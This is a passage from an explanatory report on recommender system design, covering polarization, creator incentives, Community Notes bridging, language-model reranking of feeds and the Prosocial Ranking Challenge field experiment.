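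When Schüepp and colleagues raised the average number of connections from 11 to 21, clustering fell even at d = 0. They also found fewer clusters at d = 3 than at d = 0, whether the recommender offered one, two, three or four creators. All these tests used the same rule for how opinions change, so they don't show what would happen under a different one. The work is best read as a reason to include social ties in the design, since a recommender that diversifies each feed separately may achieve little if people mostly talk to friends who agree with them.

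### Steering toward a target

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, by Giulia De Pasquale (who also co-wrote the RS(d) paper) and colleagues, treats the whole problem as one for control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. A recommender could do the same with a collective outcome.

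Their simplest example leaves out friends. A user's interest x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r moves it to (1 − α)x + αr. The recommender shows r = 1 if x is above 0.5 and r = 0 otherwise. With α at 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty recommendations.

De Pasquale and colleagues then replace some recommendations with random ones. In their simulation of 100 people, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. But random content is a weak remedy. If 20% of recommendations are random, users who stay above the midpoint are drawn toward an average of 0.9 and those who stay below it toward 0.1, so the gap between them is still 80% of what it would be without random content. De Pasquale and colleagues call the method crude and prefer to look for items that offer a different viewpoint but suit the user in other ways.

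They also describe a practical way to meet a collective target without requiring every list to meet it. Suppose a news site wants local news to receive 20% of all views over ten days. After three days, local news should have collected 6 of those 20 percentage points, but it has only 4. The site adds 0.05 to the score of every local article for each missing point, so an article with a predicted relevance of 0.55 is ranked as if it had 0.65. If a local election then brings in readers, local news catches up and the boost disappears. The site has met most of its target on a day when readers wanted local news anyway, so they lose less relevance than they would under a fixed quota on each page.

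### Can fairness raise overall performance?

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that pursuing fairness over time can improve the performance of the whole system, so fairness is not always a trade-off against utility. Their main example has three creators and 210 users. Two groups of 100 users each like creator 1 best, with a relevance of 0.9, and the second of these groups gives creator 2 a relevance of 0.4. The other 10 users like creator 2 best, also at 0.9, and give creator 1 only 0.2. Hardly anyone wants creator 3. Creators tend to leave if they reach less than about 10% of users.

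If everyone gets the best match, creator 2 reaches 10 of the 210 users, or 4.8%, and probably leaves. The small group is then left with creator 1. The table shows the total relevance under different rules, assuming for simplicity that a creator who reaches exactly 10% stays.

| Rule | Users shown creator 2 | Users shown creator 3 | Total relevance | Relevance for each user in the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
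| Best match, at first | 10 | 0 | 189.0 | 0.9 |
| Best match, after creators 2 and 3 leave | 0 | 0 | 182.0 | 0.2 |
| At least 10% of users for every creator | 21 | 21 | 164.6 | 0.9 |
| Guarantee in proportion to relevance | 21 | 0.4 | 183.2 | 0.9 |

A major drawback of guaranteeing every creator the same minimum exposure is that it forces 21 people to see creator 3. A guarantee proportional to each creator's relevance to users keeps creator 2 but gives creator 3 almost no exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer the proportional guarantee in this example, but they note that an unpopular creator may be worth keeping if nobody else represents the same viewpoint.

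The proportional guarantee raises total relevance in the long run, but only from 182.0 to 183.2. Even that gain is uncertain, because the threshold in the original example is gradual and a creator who reaches 10% of users has only an even chance of staying. Raising creator 2's share to 12% increases the chance of staying to about 88%, but total relevance falls to about 181, below what it would be if creator 2 had left. The small group benefits greatly, but part of a large group gets less relevant recommendations.

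Fairness can therefore raise overall performance in principle, but this example mainly shows a transfer from many users to a few. That transfer may still be a good reason to adopt the rule. De Pasquale and colleagues say that fairness rules can help, harm or make no difference to the groups they are meant to protect, depending on how users and creators behave. They list the shortage of validated models of that behaviour as a major obstacle.

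### Bridging

Bridging needs only ratings from people who disagree, not a theory of how opinions change. Its largest application is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate each other's, and X publishes a note if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Meta applies the same principle on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*.

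Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the method under the system's original name. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the overall mean. The rater term i_u is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line, with zero as the neutral midpoint. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The item term i_n is the remainder, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for whose side it is on.

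The product of viewpoint factors is the dot product from the first section, with just one number for the person and one for the note. An ordinary recommender would show each person the notes with the highest product. Community Notes calculates the product so that it can exclude its effect, and judges notes by the item term.

The system isn't told who is on the left or right. It finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the rater and item terms as on the viewpoint factors, so the system attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high item term only if it is more popular than viewpoint explains.

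The same method could rank posts in a feed. Suppose 80% of users belong to one political camp and 20% to the other.

| Post | Approval in the larger camp | Approval in the smaller camp | Average approval | Approval at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Ranking by average approval puts A first. For bridging, the camps are placed at 1 and −1, the general mean is 0.5 and the rater terms are zero. Post A has a viewpoint factor of 0.4 and an item term of 0, because 0.5 + 0.4 gives the larger camp's 90% and 0.5 − 0.4 gives the smaller camp's 10%. Post B has a viewpoint factor of 0 and an item term of 0.15. Bridging puts B first because its item term is higher, whatever the camps' sizes. Average approval would also favour B if the larger camp made up less than about 69% of users.

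This result depends on zero lying halfway between the camps. If zero were at the average user's position (0.6 here), post A would score 74% again and bridging would be the same as majority rule. In the real system, fitting the model determines where zero lies, so a platform that adopted this method would have to check that a large majority hadn't pulled zero toward its own side.

A high item term also doesn't guarantee that most people in each camp approve. A post with 100% approval in one camp and 40% in the other would score 70% and beat post B. X adds other requirements for notes, including a limit on the size of the viewpoint factor, which rules out the most one-sided notes.

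Using likes instead of ratings would bring back the feedback loop if people mostly see posts from their own side. A platform would need to show some posts to both sides before it could tell which ones appeal to both.

### Does bridging favour bland posts?

Critics worry that a rule based on broad approval will fill feeds with things nobody objects to. Community Notes provides some evidence for this. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.3 million notes and found that X had published about 11% of them overall. It had published 27% of those about scams and fraud, but only about 7% of those about elections or immigration and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza.

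A low publication rate isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may have good reasons to disagree about notes on a war. But X is least likely to publish corrections on the topics where they might matter most. Similarly, a pure bridging rule in a feed could rank an accurate report of police misconduct below uncontroversial posts, such as recipes, because one side dislikes the report.

Designers can limit this by comparing political posts only with other political posts, so that bridging affects which article about immigration people see but not whether they see one. They can also add the item term to predicted relevance with a moderate weight, just as λ weights a collective outcome. A user who cares about immigration would then still get posts about it. Neither adjustment helps a true claim that one side rejects, because bridging measures approval and includes no separate measure of accuracy.

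### Manipulation

Organised groups have tried to influence which notes X publishes. The Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful after the note had corrected one of the channel's claims. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another one made similar requests.

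Bridging can make such a campaign more effective when the campaigners belong to the smaller camp. Suppose 30% of that camp, or 6% of all users, agree to reject post B whatever they think of it. Approval in the smaller camp falls from 65% to about 46%. Average approval across all users drops by only 4 points, but approval at the midpoint drops by almost 10. Giving the two camps equal weight protects the minority from being outvoted, but in this example it also makes each minority rater count four times as much as a majority rater.

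Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the Community Notes model, after adjusting for ideology, gives careless and dishonest raters as much influence on the estimate of a note's quality as everyone else. They propose also estimating how sensitive each rater's ratings are to the quality of notes, so that careful raters count for more. This should also let the system reach a decision with fewer ratings. However, the system can only estimate this sensitivity by comparing a rater's ratings with other people's, so it might treat a well-founded minority opinion as carelessness.

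A small share of raters already has a large influence on where the system divides one viewpoint from another. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters supplied 23% of all ratings, and the most active 10% supplied 62%.

### When people disagree about more than one thing

Community Notes places everyone's viewpoint on a single line, but two people who vote the same way may disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to X's public data with different numbers of viewpoint factors and predicting ratings they had held back.

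| Viewpoint factors | Prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The first factor separates left from right. Adding a second improved predictions by about 6%, and a third added almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it.

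To check that the second factor represents a viewpoint and not just a topic, the researchers estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted ratings of notes on those subjects. The second factor improved the predictions more than the first did. This is strong evidence that people disagree along more than one line, but weaker evidence that the additional line is trust in institutions, because the second factor in this test matched both of the original factors only loosely and about equally. The researchers also had no direct measure of anyone's trust.

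X is less likely to publish notes that divide people more along the second line of disagreement. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least along this second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

Andreou and Sirivianos show that switching to a two-factor model wouldn't be enough for X to publish the notes that split people on the second factor. These notes have low item terms in both models, so X's current rule would still leave them unpublished. Some may just be less helpful. But people at one end of the second factor do find them helpful, whether they are on the left or the right, and a model with a single line doesn't show this.

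If a note about vaccines has support from liberals and conservatives who trust health agencies, but not from people who distrust them, it bridges the political divide but not the divide over trust in those agencies. The designer has to choose whether that counts as bridging. Requiring agreement across both divides would block more notes than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would publish more. Designers of a recommender for another country would first need to find out which divisions matter there.

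Bridging also needs enough raters. Notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of the Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that X would have published 11.7%, close to the overall rate, if Greek notes had received as many ratings as others. They recommend recruiting more raters in such languages rather than lowering the standard for publication, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small community.

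### Asking a language model to score posts

A language model can score a post before anyone has rated it. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, have a language model rate how posts bear on democratic attitudes, and then use the ratings to rank a feed. In a simple version, the score could be

predicted engagement − w × rating

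where the rating runs from 0 to 1 and is high for posts that express contempt for democratic rules or for the other party. Suppose one post has a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a rating of 0.9, while another has 0.6 and 0.1. With w at 0.3, the scores are 0.53 and 0.57, and the calmer post comes first.

Jia and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and tested the resulting feeds in an online experiment. They suggest similar functions for mental health and environmental sustainability, among other goals. They answer the objection that platforms shouldn't impose values by arguing that every feed already embeds some. That is true, but it leaves open whose definition of a democratic attitude the model should apply.

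In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues let a language model rank the whole list. They used the YouTube histories of 97 Americans and the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at each point. The model received summaries of the last ten videos watched and of the 30 candidates. In a plain prompt, the researchers asked it only to match the user's recent viewing. In a constrained prompt, they also asked it to broaden the topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

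For users with right-leaning histories, the table gives the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. A random order would give 50%.

| Order | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Plain prompt | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Constrained prompt | 43% | 24% | 29% |

Two of the three models moved such videos up when given the plain prompt, but with a few added instructions, all three moved them well below where YouTube had put them. A designer can therefore change a collective goal by editing a paragraph of text, without retraining the recommender.

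Any loss to the user is harder to judge. Ghasemian and colleagues measured relevance by how high each method ranked the video most similar to the one the user watched next. On this measure, the constrained prompt lost most of the plain prompt's gain but still did at least as well as YouTube. That comparison favors the language model, because YouTube doesn't rank by similarity and did no better than chance. In the few cases where the 30 videos included the one the user actually watched next, YouTube ranked it well above chance. The study can't show whether people would have watched or enjoyed the videos in the new lists.

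The instruction to broaden political views had less effect. The top ten videos were more politically varied under the constrained prompt than under the plain one, but not detectably more varied than YouTube's own top ten.

### Errors and political leanings

A language model can rank by politics without being instructed to. Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial viewing histories about a single topic, such as immigration, and gave models candidate videos on the same topic from across the political spectrum. With the plain prompt, all three models favoured videos that shared the political leaning of the history. When each candidate video matched either the topic or the leaning but not both, the models mostly favoured the topic match for abortion and immigration, but tended to favour the leaning match for elections.

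The choice of model can also change the outcome in ways a platform can't see. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests when a prompt explicitly asked it to favour partisan content. Whatever caused these refusals may also explain why it didn't promote extreme videos under the plain prompt, though Ghasemian and colleagues couldn't confirm this. If a platform switched models, or its supplier updated one, the politics of its feed might change even if its instructions stayed the same.

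Labelling content as extreme is error-prone. Ghasemian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label videos for their evaluation and checked a sample against human judgments. It caught 88% of the videos that people considered conspiratorial or extreme, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The two human annotators often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore disputes about what counts as extreme, which a better model wouldn't resolve.

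Errors matter more if they fall mostly on one side. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of acceptable political posts overall, but 5% of one party's and 15% of the other's, the second party loses three times as many posts. The overall accuracy looks the same as if the classifier had wrongly flagged 10% of each party's posts. The study of YouTube can't rule out such a difference, because it had few left-leaning histories and little extreme content from the left. Before a platform lets a language model demote political posts, it should measure false alarms separately for each side, using human judges from both.

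## What happens when creators adapt to the ranking rule?

The ranking rules described so far choose among existing items. But creators can see which items do well, and they may copy them, or give up if nobody sees their work. This creates a second feedback loop, in which the rule determines who gets an audience and creators' responses change what every user can choose from.

### When a creator leaves

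Suppose a platform has ten users and two creators, A and B. B quits unless at least five users see B's work in each round. Six users value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The other four value B at 1.0 and A at 0.2.

| Rule | First round | Each later round | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 10.0 | 6.8 | 71.2 |
| One of the six gets B instead | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.0 |

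If everyone gets their favourite, only four people see B, so B leaves and those four are left with A. If one more user is sent to B, that user loses 0.1 per round, but the four others each avoid losing 0.8. If the six take turns, each loses 0.1 in one round out of six. Giving everyone their favourite would be better only if the recommender's discount factor were below about 0.03, which would mean giving the future almost no weight.

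Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, extend this reasoning to any number of users and creators. Each creator c leaves if total engagement in a period falls below a threshold ν_c. Let n_q be the number of requests of type q, r(q,c) the benefit to a user who makes that request and gets creator c, and π_qc the share of those requests that the platform sends to c. Let y_c be 1 if the platform decides to keep creator c and 0 if not. In the simplest version, the platform maximises

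Σ_q Σ_c n_q π_qc r(q,c)

subject to three conditions. Every request goes to somebody (Σ_c π_qc = 1), nobody gets a creator who will leave (π_qc ≤ y_c), and every creator the platform keeps gets enough engagement to stay (Σ_q n_q π_qc ≥ ν_c y_c).

Choosing which creators to keep is the hard part, because even 50 creators can form more than 10^15 groups. Mladenov and colleagues make the problem much easier by first letting y_c take values between 0 and 1, then rounding the results. The objective includes only the benefit to users, with no separate reward for diversity, so the platform keeps creators because users will want them later.

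In simulations with both popular and niche topics, an average of 42 creators survived under this method, compared with 34 when every user got the closest match. The average mismatch between users and their recommendations fell by 40%. The method also kept more creators and raised average benefit in simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follower data, though some of the best-served users were worse off.

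Supporting creators reduced the benefit to individual users less when each further recommendation in a period mattered less to them than the one before. The platform can then use the less important recommendations to keep creators active. With the steepest decline that Mladenov and colleagues tried, the largest loss to any user was 40% of the average benefit, compared with 60% when all recommendations counted equally.

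The method assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and every creator's threshold. Accurate thresholds would be hard to learn, because a creator who knew that the platform helped creators who were about to leave would have a reason to threaten to leave. The model also assumes that no new creators join and that existing ones never improve or change topic. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews related models, including some in which creators choose the quality of their work as well as whether to stay.

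### When do creators make the same thing?

Creators who stay can move toward what is popular or look for a niche. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) shows that the choice depends partly on production costs. The paper models each item as a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. An item of length L costs L^β to make, and each user gets the item with the highest dot product with their preference vector.

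Suppose one user wants only drama, (1, 0), and another only comedy, (0, 1). A pure drama at (1, 0) is worth 1 to the first user and costs 1. A comedy drama at (1, 1) is worth 1 to both, but its length is √2, so it costs 2^(β/2). The cost per satisfied user is about 0.71 if β is 1, exactly 1 if β is 2, and 1.41 if β is 3. Specialising is therefore cheaper when β is above 2, which is also the point where Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators stop making a single genre. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes have a similarity of s, the threshold is

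β* = 2 / (1 − s)

The threshold is 4 for a similarity of 0.5 and 20 for a similarity of 0.9. Creators will make one compromise product for similar groups unless extra quality becomes extremely expensive. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold.

The number of creators affects quality. In the simplest case, with a single user and β at 2, Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula gives an average quality of 0.67 with two creators and 0.18 with ten. Each of the ten has a smaller chance of winning the user, so each invests less. Even the best of the ten items is worse on average than the better of the two (0.69 against 0.80).

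Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, leave out costs and study how much randomness the ranking contains. In an invented example that shows why randomness matters, ten creators compete for views. 80% of users want mainstream content and 20% want niche content. If all ten creators make mainstream content, each gets 10% of the views. The table shows what one of them would get by switching to niche content.

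| How much likelier a matching item is to appear than a non-matching one | Niche creator's share of views |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 18.4% |
| 10 times | 11.4% |
| 5 times | 8.9% |
| 2 times | 7.8% |

Switching to niche content benefits a creator only if the platform reliably recommends it to the niche audience. Hron and colleagues prove that when recommendations are random enough, content aimed at the average user is very close to the best choice for every creator. In simulations based on film ratings and Last.fm listening, creators converged on such content.

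A platform can still follow the earlier advice to include random recommendations, which keep a feedback loop from narrowing what people see, if it limits them to a few slots. Suppose it fills 20% of slots at random and personalises the rest perfectly. The niche creator then gets 18% of views, almost as much as with no randomness, so most of the reward for specialising remains. Making the whole ranking less precise can remove that reward.

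### Changing what creators are paid for

Even perfect personalisation may fail some users if creators earn in proportion to their views. Suppose ten creators serve twenty users, each of whom watches one video. Eleven users want football, and the other nine each want a different minor sport. If all ten creators make football videos, each gets 1.1 viewers on average, while a creator who switches to archery gets one. So nobody switches, and nine users get nothing they like, although the ten creators could satisfy everybody if one made football videos and the others each covered a different minor sport.

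Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, prove that the problem extends to a wide class of payment rules, including the common ones based on views or engagement. Rules in this class pay more for better content, and their total payments never fall when a creator improves. In large versions of the example, these rules achieve at most K/(K + 1) of the best possible welfare, where K is the number of top-ranked items that users pay attention to. This limit is half if K is 1 and about 91% if K is 10.

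Yao and colleagues propose a "backward" rule, in which a creator's reward depends on her rank and on the scores of those ranked below her. In the football example, the top creator for each user would earn the difference between her score and the next best score. Two equally good football creators would both earn nothing from football fans, so one of them would earn more by making archery videos. Creators keep moving until only one makes football videos. The rule resembles charging drivers for the delay they cause others. With the right settings, any change that raises a creator's income raises total welfare by the same amount.

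Creators might find such a rule hard to accept. Someone who built a large audience could lose all her income from it when a rival copied her well, even if her work was as good as ever. The rival would earn nothing either, but might copy her anyway to drive her out.

Platforms can also punish creators. Under the rule in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023), the platform sets each creator an individual standard and stops recommending anyone who falls below it for any user. Different standards push creators toward different specialities.

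All of this assumes that creators know which audiences exist. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead models creators who make small changes and keep those that increase their reward. In its example, one user has average tastes and four others each differ from her in a different direction. Two of the five creators get stuck serving the average user, because any small change away from her tastes loses them more reward than it gains. When the platform halves the reward for serving her, they move to the neglected users.

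To do this on a larger scale, the platform repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by exp(−α × satisfaction) and rescales the results. Suppose α is 0.5 and two groups start with equal weights. If one group's satisfaction stays at 0.4 and the other's at 0.8, the less satisfied group has about 2.7 times the other's weight after five updates. The platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving neglected users, or to show those users a wider range of creators.

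In a simulation with 200 creators who all started near the largest group's tastes, both methods raised average welfare. Payments helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones, while the wider range helped every group. This is consistent with the result on randomness by Hron and colleagues, because creators in their model already know where every audience is, while creators in this simulation learn that a neglected group exists through extra exposure to it.

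Yao and colleagues also ran a three-week test on a large short-video platform and report significant gains in engagement and content diversity. The test is better evidence than a simulation, but three weeks gives creators little time to change what they make. They also found that topics with more exposure had more new videos. The correlation was only 0.2, and it could partly arise because the platform has more videos to show on those topics.

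### When users and creators change each other

In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) model users' tastes as changing too. Tastes shift toward content users like and away from content they dislike, while creators adapt their work toward the tastes of users who like it and away from the tastes of those who don't.

Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither creators nor users change too quickly, they will almost certainly all end up in one cluster or in two opposite ones. From almost any starting point, some sequence of recommendations leads to these clusters. Because such a sequence always has some chance of occurring, it eventually does, and the clusters never break up once they form.

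The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how long polarization takes. With 100 users and a minimum chance of 1%, it guarantees only that each step of the sequence has a probability of at least 10^−200. In simulations, however, polarization usually appeared within a thousand steps.

Common diversity rules don't prevent polarization. Reserving some recommendations for random creators guarantees that the theorem's condition holds. The condition also still holds when the system gives a bonus to varied lists, and in a simulation based on film ratings, a larger bonus increased polarization. Broad recommendations give all creators much the same audience, so the creators all move in similar directions.

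Showing each user only the few most relevant creators did help. The next table comes from simulations with 50 creators. The polarization score is the average absolute similarity between pairs of creators, so it is 1 if every pair is identical or exactly opposite.

| Creators available to each user | Polarization | Relevance | Variety of each user's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
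| 25 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Fifty creators placed at random would score about 0.27, so with one creator per user, the creators stay almost as spread out as they were at the start. But each user then sees only one kind of content. This is the reverse of the diversity paradox, because collective diversity is high while individual diversity is gone.

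Lin and colleagues suggest that real systems may avoid severe polarization because they already filter out most items before ranking, as X does. The model may also overstate polarization for other reasons. The experiments on political content found little sign that people generally move away from views they dislike, and polarization fell when Lin and colleagues held part of each user's tastes fixed. Creators in the model also respond only to the reactions of people who already see their work, so none of them seeks a neglected audience. The model gives good reason to test diversity rules with creators who can respond, but it is a poor guide to what those rules would do on a real platform.

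### Giving new creators a start

A new creator has no track record, so a platform has little reason to show her work. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) describes how this problem can reinforce itself. Suppose a careful first video takes 10 units of effort and brings the creator 100 units of benefit if the platform gives it a proper trial. The effort is worthwhile only if the chance of a trial is above 10%. If the platform gives trials to only 8% of newcomers, newcomers won't make the effort, their videos will be poor, and the platform will conclude that it should give trials to even fewer. A guaranteed trial would make the effort worthwhile.

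Platforms can limit how many people see unpopular new videos by increasing exposure in stages. The simulated platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) gives a new video a small audience, then about 500 views if people respond well, and promotes it widely if it continues to do well. A larger first audience makes a good video less likely to fail by chance. For example, if videos need likes from 6% of viewers to advance, a video that 8% of people would like will fail about 18% of the time with 100 viewers, but about 4% with 500.

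*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system built for the short-video app Kwai that picks 200 users who might like each newly uploaded video. Creators upload more than 4 million videos a day, so if every match led to a view, each of the app's roughly 100 million users would see about eight new videos a day this way.

Kwai tested the system by dividing both users and creators into groups, because otherwise a video promoted in one group of users could appear in the other. One measure was how many new videos reached 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 views, but that number can rise simply because the platform shows new videos more often. The number of creators active each day is a better measure of supply, but it changes too slowly for a single short test, so Kwai measured it in a longer experiment that combined several changes.

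### Has the supply changed on real platforms?

The best-known case is Facebook's 2018 change to its main feed, which gave more weight to comments and shares. Hron and colleagues cite 2021 reporting by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, which described how Jonah Peretti, then head of the media company BuzzFeed, had warned Facebook that the change was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, political messaging reportedly became more negative.

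Peretti's warning is mainly evidence about what Facebook promoted, and he ran a business that depended on the feed. The Polish case is closer to evidence that creators adapted, since it concerns what people posted. But the update reached everyone, so nobody can compare those posts with what Polish politicians would have written under the old ranking weights.

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite similar accounts from other industries. In these accounts, musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments, and film companies made low-budget films for specific audiences because personalisation could find those audiences. These examples fit the theory that creators can move toward a common formula or toward niches, depending on the rewards.

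In the November 2026 commentary mentioned earlier, Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" for posts because creators learn from it what spreads. The argument fits the models above, but the commentary doesn't measure how much the supply of posts has changed.

The mix of posts can also change because some creators quit sooner than others, even if no one changes how they write. Suppose 20 of 100 accounts are hostile and, because they get more attention, only 1% of them stop posting each month, compared with 5% of the others. After a year, about 18 hostile accounts and 43 others remain, so the hostile share has risen from 20% to 29%.

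A study that followed only the accounts that stayed active would find no change in their behaviour, and one that looked only at all posts together couldn't tell whether creators had changed or left. A platform would need to track both changes in behaviour and departures, because the remedies differ. Changing the reward for hostile posts might influence people who are still writing, but it wouldn't necessarily bring back those who had quit.

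## What happened when redesigned feeds were tested on real users?

From September 2024 to February 2025, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five new feed rankings against the platforms' own on thousands of American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Researchers ran the experiment without the platforms' help, and Stray and colleagues published the main results in March 2026. The new rankings mostly tried to show people more good content, whereas earlier experiments had mostly removed something from the feed, such as the ranking itself or posts from like-minded sources.

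The team picked three of the rankings through a competition judged by academics. It chose the other two itself, using software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also paid part of their cost. Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of roughly the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so every group waited equally long.

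### The five rankings

"Uprank Bridging" moved posts and comments up if Jigsaw's software detected reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity or shared interests in them. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" rewarded the same six qualities but also subtracted points for insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering and moral outrage, among other things. Neither ranking added or removed anything. On average, they moved a post by about 30% of the list's length, or about 15 places in a list of 50.

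The other three rankings brought in posts from outside the feed. "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political and social issues with posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable and engaging. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict what people assume about each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the topics in the user's feed, without removing any existing posts. The added posts made up at most 15% of the feed, with half from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right.

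Only Diverse Approval tried to select posts that both sides would approve of, which is what bridging means in Community Notes. But it relied on a language model's predictions of who would approve, which the team didn't systematically check. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names select for a civil and thoughtful tone, which a post can have while appealing to only one party.

### Who took part

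More than 255,000 people started the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Recruitment cost over $400,000.

The study lost almost half of the people who installed the extension, but this early loss can't have made the groups unequal, because nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up. Later losses are a bigger worry. Only 5,700 people answered the survey just before the election, and 3,739 answered the one before the inauguration in January. Response rates were almost the same in every group, which makes serious bias less likely. The results still describe an unusual set of people, who were willing to let researchers watch their feeds for months. About 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

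The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants had to say that at least 30% of their use was on a computer, so someone at that minimum saw the platforms' ordinary feeds the other 70% of the time. A custom mobile app can avoid this limit. *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) has since used one to alter people's X timelines.

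### What changed, and what didn't

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The measure combines 0-to-100 ratings of each party with questions about having friends in each party. On the ratings alone, the gap between people's own party and the other one, which averaged 40 points, narrowed by about 1.5 points. The change in the combined measure is statistically significant, but the change in the gap falls just short, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1.

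About half of the change seems to come from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other. Neither shift is statistically significant on its own. The effect was almost the same for Democrats and Republicans. Participants also became slightly more inclined to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues found no overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even with Add News, which was designed mainly to increase it.

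People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or content that was bad for the world. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarization. The study had ten main outcomes, so one can easily look significant by chance. A common correction is to require a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if the rankings had no effect) below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The decline in experience would meet that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the fall in polarization would not, with a p-value of about 0.02.

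The next table gives the results for each ranking. Asterisks mark effects that are significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
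| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates show a decrease in polarization, which is some evidence that the overall result isn't due to chance. But the experiment can't establish which ranking is best. The estimates for single rankings have a margin of error of about 0.035 either way, so the difference between Add News and Diverse Approval could easily be due to chance. The Diverse Approval result is therefore not evidence that bridging works or that it fails.

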